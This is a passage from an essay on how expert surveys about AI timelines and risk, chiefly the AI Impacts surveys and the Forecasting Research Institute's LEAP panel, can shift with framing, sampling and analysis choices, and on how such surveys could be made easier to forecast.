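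The weighting of the two framings could move the date furthest. If respondents given fixed years still forecast waits twice as long as those given fixed probabilities, a combined wait of 11 years means about 16 years in the first group and 8 in the second. The fixed-years group alone would give 2042, the same year as the whole 2024 sample. If AI Impacts dropped the other framing, journalists could report that researchers' forecasts hadn't changed in two years, when the combined date had moved five years earlier. Few readers would notice, since the headline date comes from what AI Impacts called a "complicated aggregate forecast" in 2022.

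Data-cleaning rules had small effects in the past, but the next wave may need a new one. The gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey, so it can't fit a respondent who enters zero years because they think HLMI already exists. The choice of rule would matter little if few people answered this way. If 5% did, counting them as certain rather than dropping them would shorten the combined forecast of the time until HLMI by about ten months.

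AI Impacts also measured response rates by group in 2023. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and women were about 66% as likely. If 40% of the invited researchers had Asian degrees, they would make up about 34% of respondents. Their forecasts in 2023 were eleven years earlier than everyone else's, so weighting them at 40% would move the overall forecast about eight months earlier.

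The four smaller changes in the table would add up to about four years if they all happened at once. The whole expected change, from 2042 to 2037, is five years.

Forecasters face an even larger problem if they don't specify how the answers will be analysed. From the same 2023 answers, AI Impacts got 2047 and Adamczewski, who pooled HLMI and FAOL, got 2073. The LessWrong forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* summarises Adamczewski's work, and its author offers to bet against people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert does. If two people bet on what experts will say in a new survey, both could claim to have won, each using one of these methods on the same answers.

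The most quoted risk figure is even less stable. The 2024 median for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, but only 51% of the pooled answers that Portfolio reports were at least that high. If that share fell just below half, the median would probably drop back to about 5%. With about 1,500 answers in each survey, chance alone would push the share below half about three times in ten. Headlines could therefore report that researchers' fear of AI had halved when their opinions had not changed. The mean, or the share of answers of at least 10%, would be a much steadier measure to forecast.

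### LEAP's scenarios for 2030

Forecasts of expert opinion can also be mistaken for forecasts of AI progress itself, as happened with one question in LEAP's first survey. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked its panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* first presented all three shares as probabilities, which the institute later had to correct.

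Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected first to the survey's scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and wanted an option in which AI hardly improves. Without that option, respondents may treat the slow scenario as the lowest sensible answer and raise their forecasts, an effect known as anchoring.

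Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so any progress short of the slow scenario would count as slow. He added that some respondents thought AI had already reached that scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, pointed out that panelists could express low expectations in other questions. Both replies are fair, but neither shows how large the anchoring effect was. Measuring it would require giving a random part of the panel a different set of scenarios. Murphy said the institute was building tests of framing into LEAP.

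People in 2025 disagree about whether AI has already reached the slow scenario, so panelists looking at the same systems in 2030 may vote differently because they read the scenario's description differently. Forecasters then have to predict how panelists will read the description as well as how AI will progress.

Bouchard also objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. She compared the question to asking volcanologists what percentage of their profession will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster might then answer 100% if they think an eruption is 51% likely, but 0% if they think it is 49% likely.

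The volcano example depends on which number people think they should report. If the 51% believer reports the average of the possible shares, weighted by how likely each is, she answers 51%, and her forecast of the share does equal her probability. If she reports the most likely share, she answers 100%. Her best answer is the average if the scoring rule penalizes the square of the error, and the median, which is also 100% here, if the penalty is proportional to the error.

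Even if every panelist reports an average, the share and the probability are the same only when the vote is close to unanimous. One forecaster might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone votes for it, and that otherwise nobody will. Another might be sure that 2030 will be confusing and that 23% of the panel will see rapid progress. Both answer 23%, but the second sees no chance of a majority for the rapid scenario. An average share of 23% implies only that the chance of a majority is between 0% and 46%. It can't be higher, because a chance above 46% of getting at least half the votes would by itself push the average above 23%.

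Murphy defended the method, saying that it gives the question a definite outcome, which lets the institute reward accuracy, and that averaging many people's judgments tends to work well. He acknowledged that some people find the method unintuitive and that the report should have explained it more clearly. By 2 December 2025, after further argument from a forum user called titotal, the institute had changed the wording. The correction made the number accurate but less useful to a reader who wants to know how likely rapid progress is. The institute could have avoided this by also asking each panelist for that probability.

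### Will later experts know better?

People who forecast expert opinion assume that it is a good stand-in for the truth, and a simple argument supports this. Suppose the experts of 2030 will be well calibrated, so that events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. If a forecaster thinks they are equally likely to give some catastrophe a 10% or a 30% chance, her own probability must be 20%, the average of the two. Forecasting a calibrated group's opinion is therefore the same task as forecasting the event. Carlsmith used the same rule in his argument about predictable updating.

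The record gives some reason to prefer later expert opinion. On the Putnam competition, the 2016 forecast was off by about 24 years and the 2023 forecast by at most eight. A researcher in 2016 who had known the 2023 answer would have made a more accurate forecast by adopting it.

Knowing the next wave's answer doesn't always make a forecast more accurate, though. The FAOL date moved later between 2016 and 2022, then much earlier by 2023. If the 2023 answer was nearer the truth, someone who switched from the 2016 answer to the 2022 one moved away from it.

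The people counted as experts may also change. Researchers who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to enter the field or stay in it, and some of those who are most afraid of it leave their jobs. This can make the group more confident that AI will matter, or less worried about it, without anyone learning anything new. Experts also share their colleagues' mood. If the next survey goes out a month after a serious accident, the answers will reflect the accident, so a forecaster has to predict the mood as well as the evidence.

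Forecasts of what experts will say about extinction have a further bias, because a later survey takes place only if people are still alive to answer it. Suppose a forecaster puts the total risk at 10%, including 2 percentage points before the survey. If experts later share her view and have learned only that humanity has survived so far, they will put the remaining risk at 8 out of 98, or 8.2%. A correct forecast of their answer would understate the total risk as she sees it today. The difference is small in this example, but it grows with the share of the risk that falls before the survey.

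Forecasts of expert opinion can also be circular. When forecasters try to match later experts, and those experts read the forecasts, the two groups can agree without either having looked at the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this problem, that forecasts shape what they predict, among the limitations of current methods. It recommends that governments prepare for a range of futures and choose in advance which observable events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. Such events are harder to dispute than opinions, although someone still has to decide when they have happened.

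Forecasting later expert opinion is useful on questions where the experts will have seen much of the answer by then, such as whether AI can do a particular job in 2030. It is much less useful for extinction. The experts of 2030 will know more about how AI systems behave, but they still won't have seen whether AI causes extinction.

### Making expert opinion easier to forecast

Survey organisers can remove some of the uncertainty unrelated to opinion, but each way of doing so costs money or makes the results less accurate or less up to date.

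One option is to name a fixed group in advance, such as everyone who answered the 2023 wave, and commit to asking the same people again. New conferences and newcomers to the field then couldn't change the result. But people move, retire and stop answering. When Zhang and colleagues wrote again to the 2016 respondents after three years, 24% replied. The same rate among the 2,778 respondents of 2023 would give about 660 people, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. A fixed group also soon stops representing a field that grows as fast as this one. The question about Nick Bostrom uses a fixed group of one, so nobody has to define a sample, but the result depends on whether he happens to state an opinion.

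Running a panel alongside a fresh sample avoids most of that loss, because the fresh sample still shows what the field thinks now. Panels also measure change more precisely for their size, because comparing each person's new answer with their old one cancels out the large differences between people. If the old and new answers have a correlation of 0.75, a panel of 400 people measures a change as precisely as two fresh samples of 1,600 each. But the organisers have to keep names linked to answers for years, which some respondents may dislike, and, as with LEAP, answering repeatedly may change the panelists' views. Panelists also have to be paid. AI Impacts describes spending about $100,000 to send $50 each to 2,000 people in many countries, and calls getting the money to them miserable. A panel of 400 on the same terms would cost another $20,000 per wave, plus the work of tracing people who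 have moved.

Keeping the wording and the analysis code the same takes less work, and AI Impacts has largely kept the wording. Small differences in a definition can matter a great deal. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave advanced AI an even chance of existing by 2060, but in a follow-up survey, which used a definition centred on cheap AI fully replacing human labour, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The code released with *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lets anyone run the same analysis on new answers. But keeping everything the same also preserves mistakes, such as the 40-year horizon in the HLMI question, and leaves no good way to handle answers that nobody foresaw. AI Impacts could publish results from both the old and the improved code, but then people could choose the one they prefer. It could also give half the respondents new wording to measure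 the difference, but that would halve the sample for each version.

If organisers report results by subgroup, readers can use the composition formula to separate changes in who was surveyed from changes in their answers. Organisers could publish the HLMI date for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone, for people with Asian degrees and for each framing. But subgroups quickly become small. Of the 1,714 people who gave usable HLMI forecasts in 2023, about 860 got each framing, so a group that makes up a tenth of the sample has only about 86 people in each. Chance alone will make some groups seem to have changed their minds, and journalists will tend to report those. Publishing results for very small groups could also reveal who gave which answer.

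A forecasting question can use these remedies even if the survey organisers don't. Suppose that before the end of 2027, AI Impacts surveys people who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2025. The question could ask what 50% year for HLMI their answers will give, using the code from the 2024 wave and equal weight on the two framings. A separate question would ask how likely the survey is to take place. Forecasters could then spend nearly all their effort on what researchers will think and who will reply. But the survey would mostly miss people at the leading companies who have stopped publishing, and their opinions may matter most.
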